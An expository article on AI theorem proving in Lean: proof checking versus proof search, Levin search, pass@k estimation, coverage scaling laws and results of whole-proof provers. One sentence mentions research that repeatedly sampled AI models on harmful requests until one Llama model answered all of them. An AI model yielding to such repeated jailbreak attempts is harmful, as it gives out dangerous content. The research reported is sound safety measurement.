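# Generator–verifier gaps and test-time search in AI theorem proving

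## Checking a proof and finding one

A proof assistant is a computer program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and mechanically checks every step of each proof. Most AI research on mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean, whose users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, but it took days, far longer than the contestants had.

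A machine can check whether a complete formal proof is correct without a mathematician's help, but finding the proof may take a person years. An AI system can therefore guess a proof, submit it to a proof assistant, and guess again, as many times as its budget allows. The generator, in practice usually a language model, proposes candidates. The verifier accepts or rejects them, whether or not its verdicts are reliable. The proof assistant Lean is an exact checker, meaning a verifier that decides mechanically whether a candidate meets a fully formal criterion.

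### A small theorem in Lean

The theorem below comes from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the introductory manual.

```lean
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p :=
  sorry
```

The first line is the formal statement. It takes two propositions, p and q, together with a proof of each, under the names hp and hq, and it claims that "p and q and p" holds. The word `sorry` sits where the proof should go. If the user replaces it with an underscore, Lean displays what remains to do, the goal state:

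```lean
p : Prop, q : Prop, hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p
```

Everything to the left of the symbol ⊢ is available for use, and the right side is what the user still has to prove. Tactics are commands that transform this state. The user writes the word `by` in place of `sorry`, and after it five tactics that finish the job:

```lean
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
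```

`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B together make a proof of "A and B". Applying it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, p and q ∧ p. The command `exact hp` closes the first, because `hp` is a proof of p. The second use of `And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, which the last two lines close.

The tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof itself is an object that Lean assembles in the background, the proof term, and the current edition of Lean's manual shows how to print it:

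```lean
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

This term is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the three proofs that the statement requires, in order. A two-line script in the manual produces the same term. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, then checks that the term fits the statement. In Lean a proposition is a type, like "integer" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by type-checking it. Here it does little more than look up hp, hq and hp and confirm that they prove p, q and p. Lean would reject ⟨hp, hp, hq⟩ because the second item must be a proof of q.

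*Tactics Reference*, a chapter of an online book on Lean, traces the division of labour between tactics and kernel to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s. LCF let users add any proof-finding procedure but passed all proof construction through a small trusted core. If the kernel works as intended, the worst a tactic can do is fail to prove anything, even if it is full of bugs or a language model chose it at random.

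Lean's checking has one deliberate hole, `sorry`, which closes any goal. The Lean community's guide to writing tactics explains that it fills the goal with an artificial term of the required type, and gives 1 = 2 as an example. Lean still compiles the file, but prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. People rely on this to sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later. Anyone who runs an AI prover has to count the warning as a rejection.

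A valid tactic can also turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Lean can prove 2 + 3 = 5 in one step, by calculation. In an example from the manual, the user first applies the tactic `generalize 3 = x`, which replaces 3 with an arbitrary number. The goal becomes 2 + x = 5, which can't be proved. Lean raises no error, because a proof of the general claim would also prove the original one. The checker prevents false theorems from being accepted, but a user can still make bad choices while trying to prove a true one.

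Most test sets for AI provers are lists of formal statements with `sorry` in place of the proof. miniF2F contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and PutnamBench contains problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. For formal-imo, experts working with Google DeepMind wrote the past problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, except for geometry, because Mathlib lacked some of what Olympiad geometry requires. Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains, consists mainly of open problems, so for most of its entries nobody knows whether a proof exists.

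### What checking costs and what finding costs

In *Fundamentals of Computing*, the complexity theorist Leonid Levin (2020) defines a formal proof system as a computable function A that checks whether a text P is an acceptable proof and, if so, outputs the statement it proves. Checking a proof means computing A(P). Finding a proof of a statement s means inverting A by searching for a P with A(P) = s. Levin's research overview *Hardness of Search Problems* compares this to factoring, since multiplying two numbers is easy but recovering them from the product seems hard. Likewise, a machine can easily extract the theorem from a proof, but finding a proof of a given theorem seems hard.

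Checking a proof is the easier task. In textbook logic, the checker compares each line with the rules and the earlier lines, so the time grows as a small power of the proof's length. In Lean, the time also depends on how much calculation the proof requires, because the kernel accepts some equations by calculating both sides. A proof a few characters long can therefore take a long time to check.

Finding a proof is the harder task. Suppose first that the proof can have at most n symbols. The search is then finite, since a machine can try every string of up to n symbols, but with 100 symbols to choose from, a limit of 50 gives more than 10^100 strings. This bounded problem belongs to the class NP, which contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The input's size has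 to include n itself, not just the number of digits in n, or the checker would not have time to read the proof. Whether every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question.

Gödel (1956) had raised a version of this question for proofs in a letter to John von Neumann. He imagined a machine that decides whether a formula F of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the largest number of steps the machine needs for any formula F. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine, and knew only that it grows at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

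Gödel considered this entirely possible. If trial and error takes N steps, growth like n or n² would cut that to about log N or (log N)², and he pointed out that number theory already had reductions of that size. He wondered whether one was also possible for testing whether a number is prime. It is, and Levin's notes contain a fast randomized test. No fast method is known for finding the factors of a number that fails the test on an ordinary computer. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can count as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

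Gödel's question is still open. Levin remarked in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that no one had yet proved that finding mathematical proofs takes more time than verifying them, and no one has since. He did show that if any search problem with easily checked solutions has no fast algorithm, then proof search has none either. No one has found fast algorithms for thousands of such problems, which is strong circumstantial evidence for a gap, but only in the worst case. Levin warns in *Hardness of Search Problems* that hard instances may be extremely rare and might never turn up. The theorems mathematicians care about are hardly a random sample, and we can learn little from complexity theory about how hard they are to prove, so the gap for them is an empirical question.

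The same short paper contains a second theorem, which is the closest theoretical result to a blueprint for generate-and-check systems. For any search problem with an efficient checker, one algorithm is as fast as the best possible, up to a constant factor and a small additive term. Levin did not describe the algorithm in 1973. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) explains the idea from Levin's later work, which is to try candidates in order of the length of the program that produces them plus the logarithm of that program's running time.

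One way to arrange this is in rounds. Round k runs every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ k for 2^(k − ℓ(p)) steps and passes whatever it prints to the checker, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most one and the round takes at most 2^k steps. If some program p finds and checks a solution in t steps, it receives enough time by about round ℓ(p) + log₂ t, and all the rounds up to then take at most about 4 × 2^ℓ(p) × t steps in total. The factor 2^ℓ(p) does not depend on the problem instance, so it counts as a constant.

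Levin search needs no understanding of mathematics. Nearly all the programs it runs are useless, but this is tolerable because the checker accepts nothing false. Its drawback is the constant factor in its running time, which is about 10^30 for a program 100 bits long. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a program that contained them would be about 48 billion bits long, and the factor would be 2 to that power. By Levin's account, Andrei Kolmogorov found the optimal algorithm too abstract and straightforward to be worth publishing, and agreed to support the paper only if it also included the hardness results. His judgment was right as engineering advice. Modern provers change the order in which candidates are tried, using training to put the plausible ones first.

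Trakhtenbrot adds that the optimality claim covers only inputs that have a solution. If a statement has no proof and proof length is unlimited, the search runs forever.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Levin's notes contain the ingredients of the argument, which applies to any consistent theory that is "rich". This means roughly that the theory can prove "program x outputs 0" whenever that is true and refute it whenever x outputs 1. Ordinary arithmetic is rich in this sense. Suppose an algorithm D could decide, for every statement, whether the theory proves it. Then we could write a program x that applies D to the statement "x outputs 0", and outputs 1 if D returns "provable" and 0 if D returns "not provable". (A standard theorem lets a program refer to its own text in this way.) If D returns "provable", x outputs 1, so the theory refutes a statement that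 it also proves, and is inconsistent. If D returns "not provable", x outputs 0, so the statement is true, the theory proves it, and D is wrong. Both cases contradict our assumptions, so no such D exists.

Hubert and colleagues report how much computation AlphaProof used for competition problems. The main phase of its training took about 80,000 days of computation on a single TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, or 20 days on 4,000 of them. On a new problem, the trained system might search for two minutes on one chip or for 12 chip-hours. For each of the hardest problems, it also trained further, which took hundreds of chip-days. Lean typically checks a finished proof of this kind in seconds.

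### Two kinds of gap

People use the phrase "generator–verifier gap" for the amount by which judging a candidate is cheaper, or more reliable, than producing a correct one. These are different quantities. The cost gap compares the work of judging with the work of finding, and that is what Gödel and Levin wrote about. The accuracy gap concerns a particular model: it judges answers correctly more often than one would expect from how well it produces them. (Putting a number on this takes some care, since a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right; the formula comes with the discussion of unreliable verifiers.)

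Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, cite several studies in which language models verify answers better than they generate them, and suggest that complexity theory may explain this. In their formal example, finding a model's most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. To test whether these probabilities help judge answers, they drew 50 responses to each question across seven models and six tasks, and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, the usual shortcut of taking the most likely next word at every step.

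A model's own scores can carry information about correctness that its ordinary output does not use. The appeal to complexity theory is less convincing, because the theory explains why a highly probable response takes a lot of computation to find but not why it should be correct. The paper explicitly treats that link between probability and correctness as an assumption and supports it with experiments.

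An accuracy gap and a compute gap can each occur without the other. Suppose a model writes a ten-page argument and then, asked whether it is right, answers "yes" in one word, as it would for any argument. The judgment takes almost no compute, but it is worthless. Now suppose a model answers a counting problem immediately, then checks the answer by going through all the cases one at a time. The check takes a hundred times as long as the answer did but is far more reliable, so this model has an accuracy gap, but its compute gap is reversed.

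Checking a claim can also take more work than producing it, for a reason unrelated to models. Suppose someone picks two large primes, multiplies them, and announces that the product has exactly two prime factors. This takes a moment, but a judge who sees only the product knows of no practical way to confirm the claim short of something like factoring. If the announcement includes the primes, the judge needs only one multiplication and two primality tests. The claim is the same in both cases, so the gap between generating and checking depends on what the generator must provide as well as on the question. Much of a proof assistant's advantage comes from requiring the complete proof.

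### Cases that strain the definition

A logical formula in n variables, each true or false, is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. An assignment that works is its own certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and evaluate the formula. The claim that no assignment works has no such obvious certificate. Checking every case means checking 2^n assignments, and at n = 306 that number matches Levin's upper bound on the number of atoms in the visible universe. Many unsatisfiable formulas have much shorter refutations that a machine can check, but nobody knows whether all of them do. Trakhtenbrot stresses that the definition of NP requires a fast check only for "yes" answers.

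Theorem proving has the same asymmetry. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each of its training problems. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean checks it like any other proof. If time runs out before AlphaProof finds either, the problem stays undecided. The failed search may be some evidence about the problem, but it produces no proof for Lean's kernel to check.

Checking is harder in chess. A player who announces checkmate in two can prove it with a small table of replies, but a player who says that a quiet move wins in the long run would have to answer every reply by the opponent, then every reply after that. With 30 possible replies a turn, ten turns give 30^10 lines of play, about 6 × 10^14. Levin's notes cite proofs that chess on an n × n board is complete for exponential time, that is, as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. It follows that no fast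 algorithm can evaluate every position, whereas the corresponding claim for NP is unproven. If every winning position had a short certificate that a machine could check quickly, the problem would be in NP, and NP would then contain everything solvable in exponential time, which few complexity theorists believe. These results concern boards of growing size, not the ordinary 8 × 8 one, but a player facing a strong move has a similar difficulty. The rules of chess provide an exact check for legal moves and checkmate but not for good moves, so a judge has to search much as the player did or trust someone.

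A difficulty particular to formal proof is that some short statements have only extremely long proofs. Suppose some computable function f gave a limit, so that every provable statement of m symbols had a proof of at most f(m) symbols. Then a machine could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every string up to that length, but provability is undecidable. So no computable function of a statement's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Checking a proof is still fast relative to the proof's length, but that doesn't help if the proof is too long to fit in the universe.

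Proofs in ordinary prose matter most in practice, since nearly all mathematics is written this way. Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) contains a small example. Levin's 1973 paper states its theorems without full proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who was using the AI model Claude to translate the paper, asked Claude to fill them in. Claude returned proof sketches with the caveat that they were educated guesses, and Fortnow told his readers to judge for themselves. Judging such a sketch is hard because an expert has to reconstruct the skipped steps and may end up redoing most of the proof. Whether checking a prose proof takes less work than finding one therefore varies from one argument to the next.

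Hubert and colleagues describe the usual substitutes for an exact check. Researchers compare the final answer with a known one, or they use a system they can't fully trust to compare the reasoning with a reference proof. Both methods require that someone has already solved the problem. Translating the argument into Lean restores the exact check, but only for the formal statement, which may not match what the author meant.

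### What the generator has to supply

Even a perfect checker only rejects wrong candidates, so something else has to propose the right ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a system needs 1/p attempts on average. The proof of the simple theorem above can be written in twelve characters, ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩. There are 10^24 strings of that length over an alphabet of 100 symbols, and only a handful would pass, so a generator that typed at random would need about 10^23 attempts. With the same kernel, a generator that picked a suitable tactic half the time at each of the five steps would need 32.

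Huang and colleagues obtain a version of this limit for models that act as their own verifiers. Their lower bounds show that when the original model places very little probability on good responses, the number of samples needed to improve it becomes very large. They also show that a method that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can avoid this bound. The method changes what the generator proposes and leaves the verifier unchanged.

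Levin search can eventually solve every solvable problem because it gives every program some share of the running time, but the shares are too small for the method to be useful. A practical prover needs a generator with a good enough chance of proving a given theorem in the available computer time, and that chance has to come from training or from better use of the attempts.

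## Repeated sampling and what pass@k measures

The simplest way to use an exact checker is repeated sampling, which means drawing many complete proofs from one model and keeping any that Lean accepts. A language model picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by its probabilities, so the same request usually gives a different proof each time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

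pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A prover that succeeds on a theorem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@300 of about 0.95. Averaging pass@k over a set of problems gives coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. They could make exactly k attempts on each problem and count the problems solved, but that count can vary a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier estimate to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. They made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

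1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The formula comes from picking k of the n attempts at random. Of the C(n, k) possible batches, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance that a random batch contains no correct attempt. All the attempts came from the same model in the same way, so any batch of k is a fair sample and fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the batches leaves that expected value unchanged. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it averages out to the true pass@k.

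Suppose a model produces 3 correct proofs in 200 attempts, and we want pass@50. The first correct proof falls outside a random batch of 50 with probability 150/200, the second then falls outside with probability 149/199, and the third with probability 148/198. The batch therefore misses all three with probability about 0.42, so the estimate is 0.58. The shortcut of substituting 3/200 for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^50 gives only 0.53.

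The shortcut gives a lower number because it amounts to drawing 50 times from the 200 attempts and putting each one back before the next draw. Some attempts are drawn more than once, so the 50 draws contain only about 44 different attempts on average. Algebraically, (1 − p)^k curves upward as a function of p, so errors in the estimate of p raise its average even though the errors themselves average to zero, and the shortcut therefore underestimates pass@k on average.

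Even an unbiased estimate can be badly wrong for a single theorem. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, 200 attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero for every k. The formula also doesn't work for k larger than n. When k equals n, it returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so it has no less variance than simple counting. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and used k no larger than 100.

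### Picking out the correct attempt

Pass@k gives credit for a correct attempt even if nobody could have identified it. Chen and colleagues note that it measures performance when an oracle picks the best of k samples. They tested a version of Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, using unit tests that run each program on sample inputs and check the outputs. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 samples, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the one sample out of 100 with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), 44.5% passed.

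A user without the tests would therefore get 44.5%, not 77.5%, from this method. In formal theorem proving, Lean serves as the oracle, and anyone can run it. A pass@1000 of 90% means that a user who makes 1,000 attempts per theorem will get accepted proofs for about 90% of theorems like those in the test. For prose proofs, the same number would only be an upper limit on the share of theorems for which a perfect reader could pick out a correct proof.

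Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how wide this difference becomes at up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They mainly used Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are now old. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions with short final answers, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried selecting one final answer from the samples, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

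Majority voting stops improving once there are enough samples to identify the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The correct answer might win by luck with a few samples, but the wrong answer is almost certain to win with 10,000. A reward model could in principle recognise a rare correct answer, but the one that Brown and colleagues used could not do so reliably.

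They also tested formal proof, on 130 Lean problems from miniF2F. The prompt contained five example proofs, and each attempt could be at most 200 tokens long. Coverage rose with the number of attempts, and both Llama models eventually solved more problems than OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o did in one attempt. Since Lean checks every sample, higher coverage meant more theorems proved. For the same total computation, the 8-billion-parameter model always covered more of these problems than the 70-billion-parameter one, because each of its attempts took much less computation.

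### Why coverage rises so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b) often fits coverage c after k attempts, where a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. In that case, −log c falls as a power of k. When coverage is high, −log c is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. The fit was worst on the Lean problems.

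On any single problem, though, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, much faster than a power law, because each additional attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models, a family of small language models, on 128 MATH problems. They attributed the slower fall of the average across problems to how widely the problems vary in difficulty.

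In an invented set of 126 theorems, the model succeeds on 64 once in 10 attempts, on 32 once in 100, on 16 once in 1,000, on 8 once in 10,000, on 4 once in 100,000 and on 2 once in a million. The number of theorems at each success rate halves as the rate drops tenfold. In a second set of 126, the model succeeds on every theorem once in 100 attempts. The table gives the expected number of theorems still unproved in each set.

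| Attempts per theorem | Mixed set | Equal set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 114 |
| 100 | 40 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 19 | fewer than 1 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0 |

In the equal set, the share of theorems left unproved falls exponentially, and the model has proved essentially all of them by 1,000 attempts. In the mixed set, the number unproved roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is a power law, even though each theorem's chance of remaining unproved still falls exponentially at its own rate. At 100 attempts, the model has proved nearly all of the easiest 64 theorems and some of the next 32. At 1,000, it is proving some of the 16 after those. More attempts always help with some group of theorems, but each group is smaller than the one before and takes ten times as many attempts.

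Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result that the average failure rate follows a power law for large k if the density of problems with success rate p is about C·p^(b−1) near zero, where C and b are positive constants. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and larger values of p hardly matter when k is large. The average failure rate is therefore about the integral of e^(−kp)·C·p^(b−1) over p, which is about C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is constant for fixed b. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the converse holds, so if the average failure rate follows a power law, the success rates must be distributed this way near zero.

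The power law therefore depends on the problem set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from attempts to get AI models to answer harmful requests. One Llama model answered every request within the allowed number of attempts. Because no requests were resistant enough to slow the average, its curve fell faster than any power law.

Their data contain no Lean problems, so only the mathematical argument supports applying the explanation to theorem proving. The explanation also assumes that no group of problems has a success rate of exactly zero. A false formal statement has no proof, so a few such statements in a test would make the curve level off below 100%. Checking errors can have a similar effect. Brown and colleagues found one arithmetic problem on which none of the larger Llama model's 10,000 attempts was marked correct, and the official answer turned out to be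 wrong.

### Results of whole-proof provers

Whole-proof provers are language models trained to write a complete Lean proof in one go, usually after reasoning at length in ordinary language. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025), *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) and *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2026) report how such provers improve with more attempts on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. The figures below are for independent attempts, with no repair of failed proofs.

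| Prover and parameters | pass@32 | pass@1024 | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% at 8,192 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% at 8,192 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% at 2,048 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.03% at 2,048 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 61.9% of miniF2F problems with one attempt each. Allowing 32 attempts added about 20 percentage points, and allowing 8,192 added another 6.5, which reduced the unsolved share from 17.6% to 11.1%. If that share kept falling at the same rate, halving it would take about 4,000 times as many attempts. This is a rough extrapolation from two points on a small test, but it suggests that sampling alone is not a practical way to solve the remaining problems.

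The differences at the top of the table are small. Each of the 244 problems counts for 0.41 percentage points, so Pythagoras-Prover's 93.03% is two problems ahead of Goedel-Prover-V2's 92.2%, 227 against 225. A lead that small could easily be luck. Ren and colleagues give standard deviations for 1, 32 and 1,024 attempts but not for 8,192, where rerunning the whole experiment would take a lot of compute. The more interesting result is that Pythagoras-Prover made a quarter as many attempts as Goedel-Prover-V2.

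A small group of hard problems remains in miniF2F. Leang and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythagoras-Prover with two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 and found 22 problems that none of the four models solved. Half of these came from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

PutnamBench is harder than miniF2F, and additional attempts still help there. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 22 of its 658 problems with 32 attempts each, 33 with 128, and 49 with 1,024. On a later version with 672 problems, Pythagoras-Prover proved 48 with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, and 93 with 2,048. In both cases the number of solved problems roughly doubled over a range where the miniF2F score barely moved. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' account, we should expect this if many Putnam problems have per-attempt success rates between one in a hundred and one in a few thousand.

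High scores on miniF2F may also partly reflect familiarity with its problems, which have been public for years. Leang and colleagues altered each problem in two ways and retested the provers with 32 attempts. Every prover's accuracy fell, with Goedel-Prover-V2 dropping from 88.1% to 83.6% and the larger Pythagoras-Prover from 89.8% to 85.0%. Memorisation is one explanation, but the researchers checked only that the altered statements were well-formed, not that they were provable, so some may have been false or harder than the originals. Pythagoras-Prover had also trained on problems altered by a similar method, which makes its result less surprising.

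### Attempts are not a unit of cost

It is tempting to read "pass@32" as a budget, but an attempt can be almost any size. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has a mode that writes the proof directly, in about 760 tokens on average, and one that reasons first and uses about 6,750. With 8,192 direct attempts per problem, the model solved 78.3% of miniF2F. With only 32 reasoned attempts it solved 82.4%, even though it wrote about 29 times fewer tokens. Counting attempts makes the direct mode look 256 times as expensive. (Whether one very long attempt is better than many short ones is a question that comes up again with general models that work in a loop with Lean.)

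Counting tokens is better than counting attempts, but still not enough, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. At 32 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover scored higher than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has far more parameters, and neither count reflects that difference in size.

Scores are even harder to compare when a prover repairs its failed proofs. In Goedel-Prover-V2's self-correction mode, the model writes a proof and revises it up to twice using Lean's error messages, and the whole sequence counts as one attempt. This raised its miniF2F score at 32 attempts from 88.1% to 90.4%. When Lin and colleagues allowed five revisions and a longer context, the score reached 92.7%, slightly higher than the same model's score with 8,192 independent attempts.

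Leang and colleagues tried to put the two methods on the same scale. A language model looks back at all the earlier text whenever it writes a token, so text late in a long session costs more. They estimate the work of writing a tokens after an input of m tokens as

m·a + a(a + 1)/2.

The first term counts the times the model attends to the input, and the second counts the times it attends to its own output. A Pythagoras-Prover attempt on PutnamBench starts with about 285 tokens and generates about 18,700 more. A Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt with two corrections generates more than 60,000 tokens, and each correction starts with several thousand tokens of earlier work. By this measure, 184 Goedel-Prover-V2 attempts involve about as much work as 1,024 Pythagoras-Prover attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 86 problems and Pythagoras-Prover proved 88, so the two methods were about equal at matched budgets.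 The measure deliberately excludes model size and does not measure running time.

The prover in *OProver* (2026), from the research group M-A-P, looks up similar theorems that already have accepted proofs, writes an attempt, and revises it over several rounds using Lean's error messages. It solved 93.3% of miniF2F at pass@32, more than Pythagoras-Prover's 93.03% at pass@2048, which Leang and colleagues called the highest reported result a month later. Since one run can contain several proofs, we can't tell from pass@32 how many proofs Lean checked. Methods that search step by step use different units. Ren and colleagues list one such prover's budget as 2048 × 2 × 600, which has no simple conversion to complete attempts.

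### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

All these provers learn from proofs that Lean has accepted. Most also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts proofs and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning clearly raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it would have found anyway with more attempts. They call the second possibility sharpening.

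Sharpening can reduce coverage. Suppose a model solves one theorem in 20% of its attempts and another in 0.5%. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from about 10% to 40%, but average pass@1000 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The pass@k curves for the original and trained models therefore cross as k increases.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported crossing curves of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models outperformed their base models with few attempts but did worse with many. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions its base model could already produce.

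One reply is that the starting models may have been guessing. Many mathematics tests check only the final answer, and a model that makes thousands of attempts can reach a short answer by faulty reasoning. This effect could be large. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% coverage on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Yet no Pythia model solved any problem in a set of programming contests, which required working programs. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code, but a program is also much harder to guess than a number. On the other hand, they read 105 of the smaller Llama model's correct solutions to grade-school problems and found that over 90% contained sound reasoning, even on problems it rarely got right. Guessing probably explains part of the coverage of weak models on hard problems, and less of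 the coverage of stronger models on easy ones.

Formal proof largely removes this objection, because Lean doesn't accept a lucky final answer without a valid proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) reported that sharpening also appears in Lean provers, which would mean that guessed answers aren't the whole explanation. The common training method they studied reinforced proofs that were already likely and did little to reinforce rare ones, so they gave rare correct proofs a larger reward.

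Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern late in training Goedel-Prover-V2, when pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell. It occurred during both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates accepted proofs, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. Their remedy was to average the trained model's parameters with those of the model it had started from. Mixing in more of the earlier model lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture. With averaging, more reinforcement learning no longer reduced pass@32 for whole proofs, and it continued to raise pass@32 for self-correction. The researchers attribute the self-correction gain to a shortage of good examples of correction earlier in training.

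The training method is part of the explanation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover all use versions of GRPO, which draws a group of attempts on each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Ren and colleagues drew 32 attempts per theorem, and Leang and colleagues drew 8. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts on average, about 3% of groups of 32 will contain a proof, and fewer than 1% of groups of 8. The model therefore learns mainly from theorems it can already prove fairly often, and it improves on the very hard ones only if what it learns carries over.

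A similar effect appears without any training. Lowering a language model's temperature, a sampling setting, makes likely text even more likely. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A user who can make many attempts wants more variety than a user who can make only one, so one score isn't enough to tell whether a model suits both.

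The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Leang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave Pythagoras-Prover only modest gains over supervised training on a large set of carefully ordered proofs. They take this as a sign that the supervised training was good enough to leave little room for improvement. The result also fits the view that this kind of reinforcement learning adds little that is new.

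Some of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a model "can" prove a theorem. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every solvable problem with unlimited attempts. In that sense, training could never add an ability. As with Levin search, the practical question is whether the model finds a proof within a feasible compute budget. Training that raises a theorem's success rate from one in a billion to one in a thousand only makes an existing solution more likely, but for practical purposes the model has learned to prove the theorem.

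By that standard, training as a whole has clearly extended what provers can do. Lin and colleagues began with general-purpose Qwen3 models and first trained them on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had found. With 32 attempts per theorem, the resulting 32-billion-parameter prover came within a percentage point of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score with 8,192. With 8,192 attempts, it solved 92.2%, compared with 88.9% for the older prover. It is harder to say how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning, because the new prover also had a different starting model and many new training problems. A cleaner test would give the same prover thousands of attempts at the same theorems just before and just after reinforcement learning, but Lin and colleagues compare training stages only up to 32 attempts.

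## Tree search over proof steps

A single wrong step invalidates a whole-proof attempt. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model picks each one correctly with probability 0.3. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.3^10, or about once in 170,000 samples. If an oracle recognised each correct step as soon as the model proposed it, the model could keep that step and move on to the next. It would then need about 3.3 proposals per step on average, or 33 for the whole proof.

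Tree search is meant to get closer to those 33 proposals. The prover proposes one tactic at a time, runs it in Lean, and stores the resulting goal state so it can return later and try another tactic from there. The stored states form a tree with the theorem at its root.

### What Lean can check after each step

Lean can fill part of the oracle's role. It certifies that a tactic is legal in the current state and that a goal has been closed, but it can't measure whether a legal tactic has brought the proof closer to completion.

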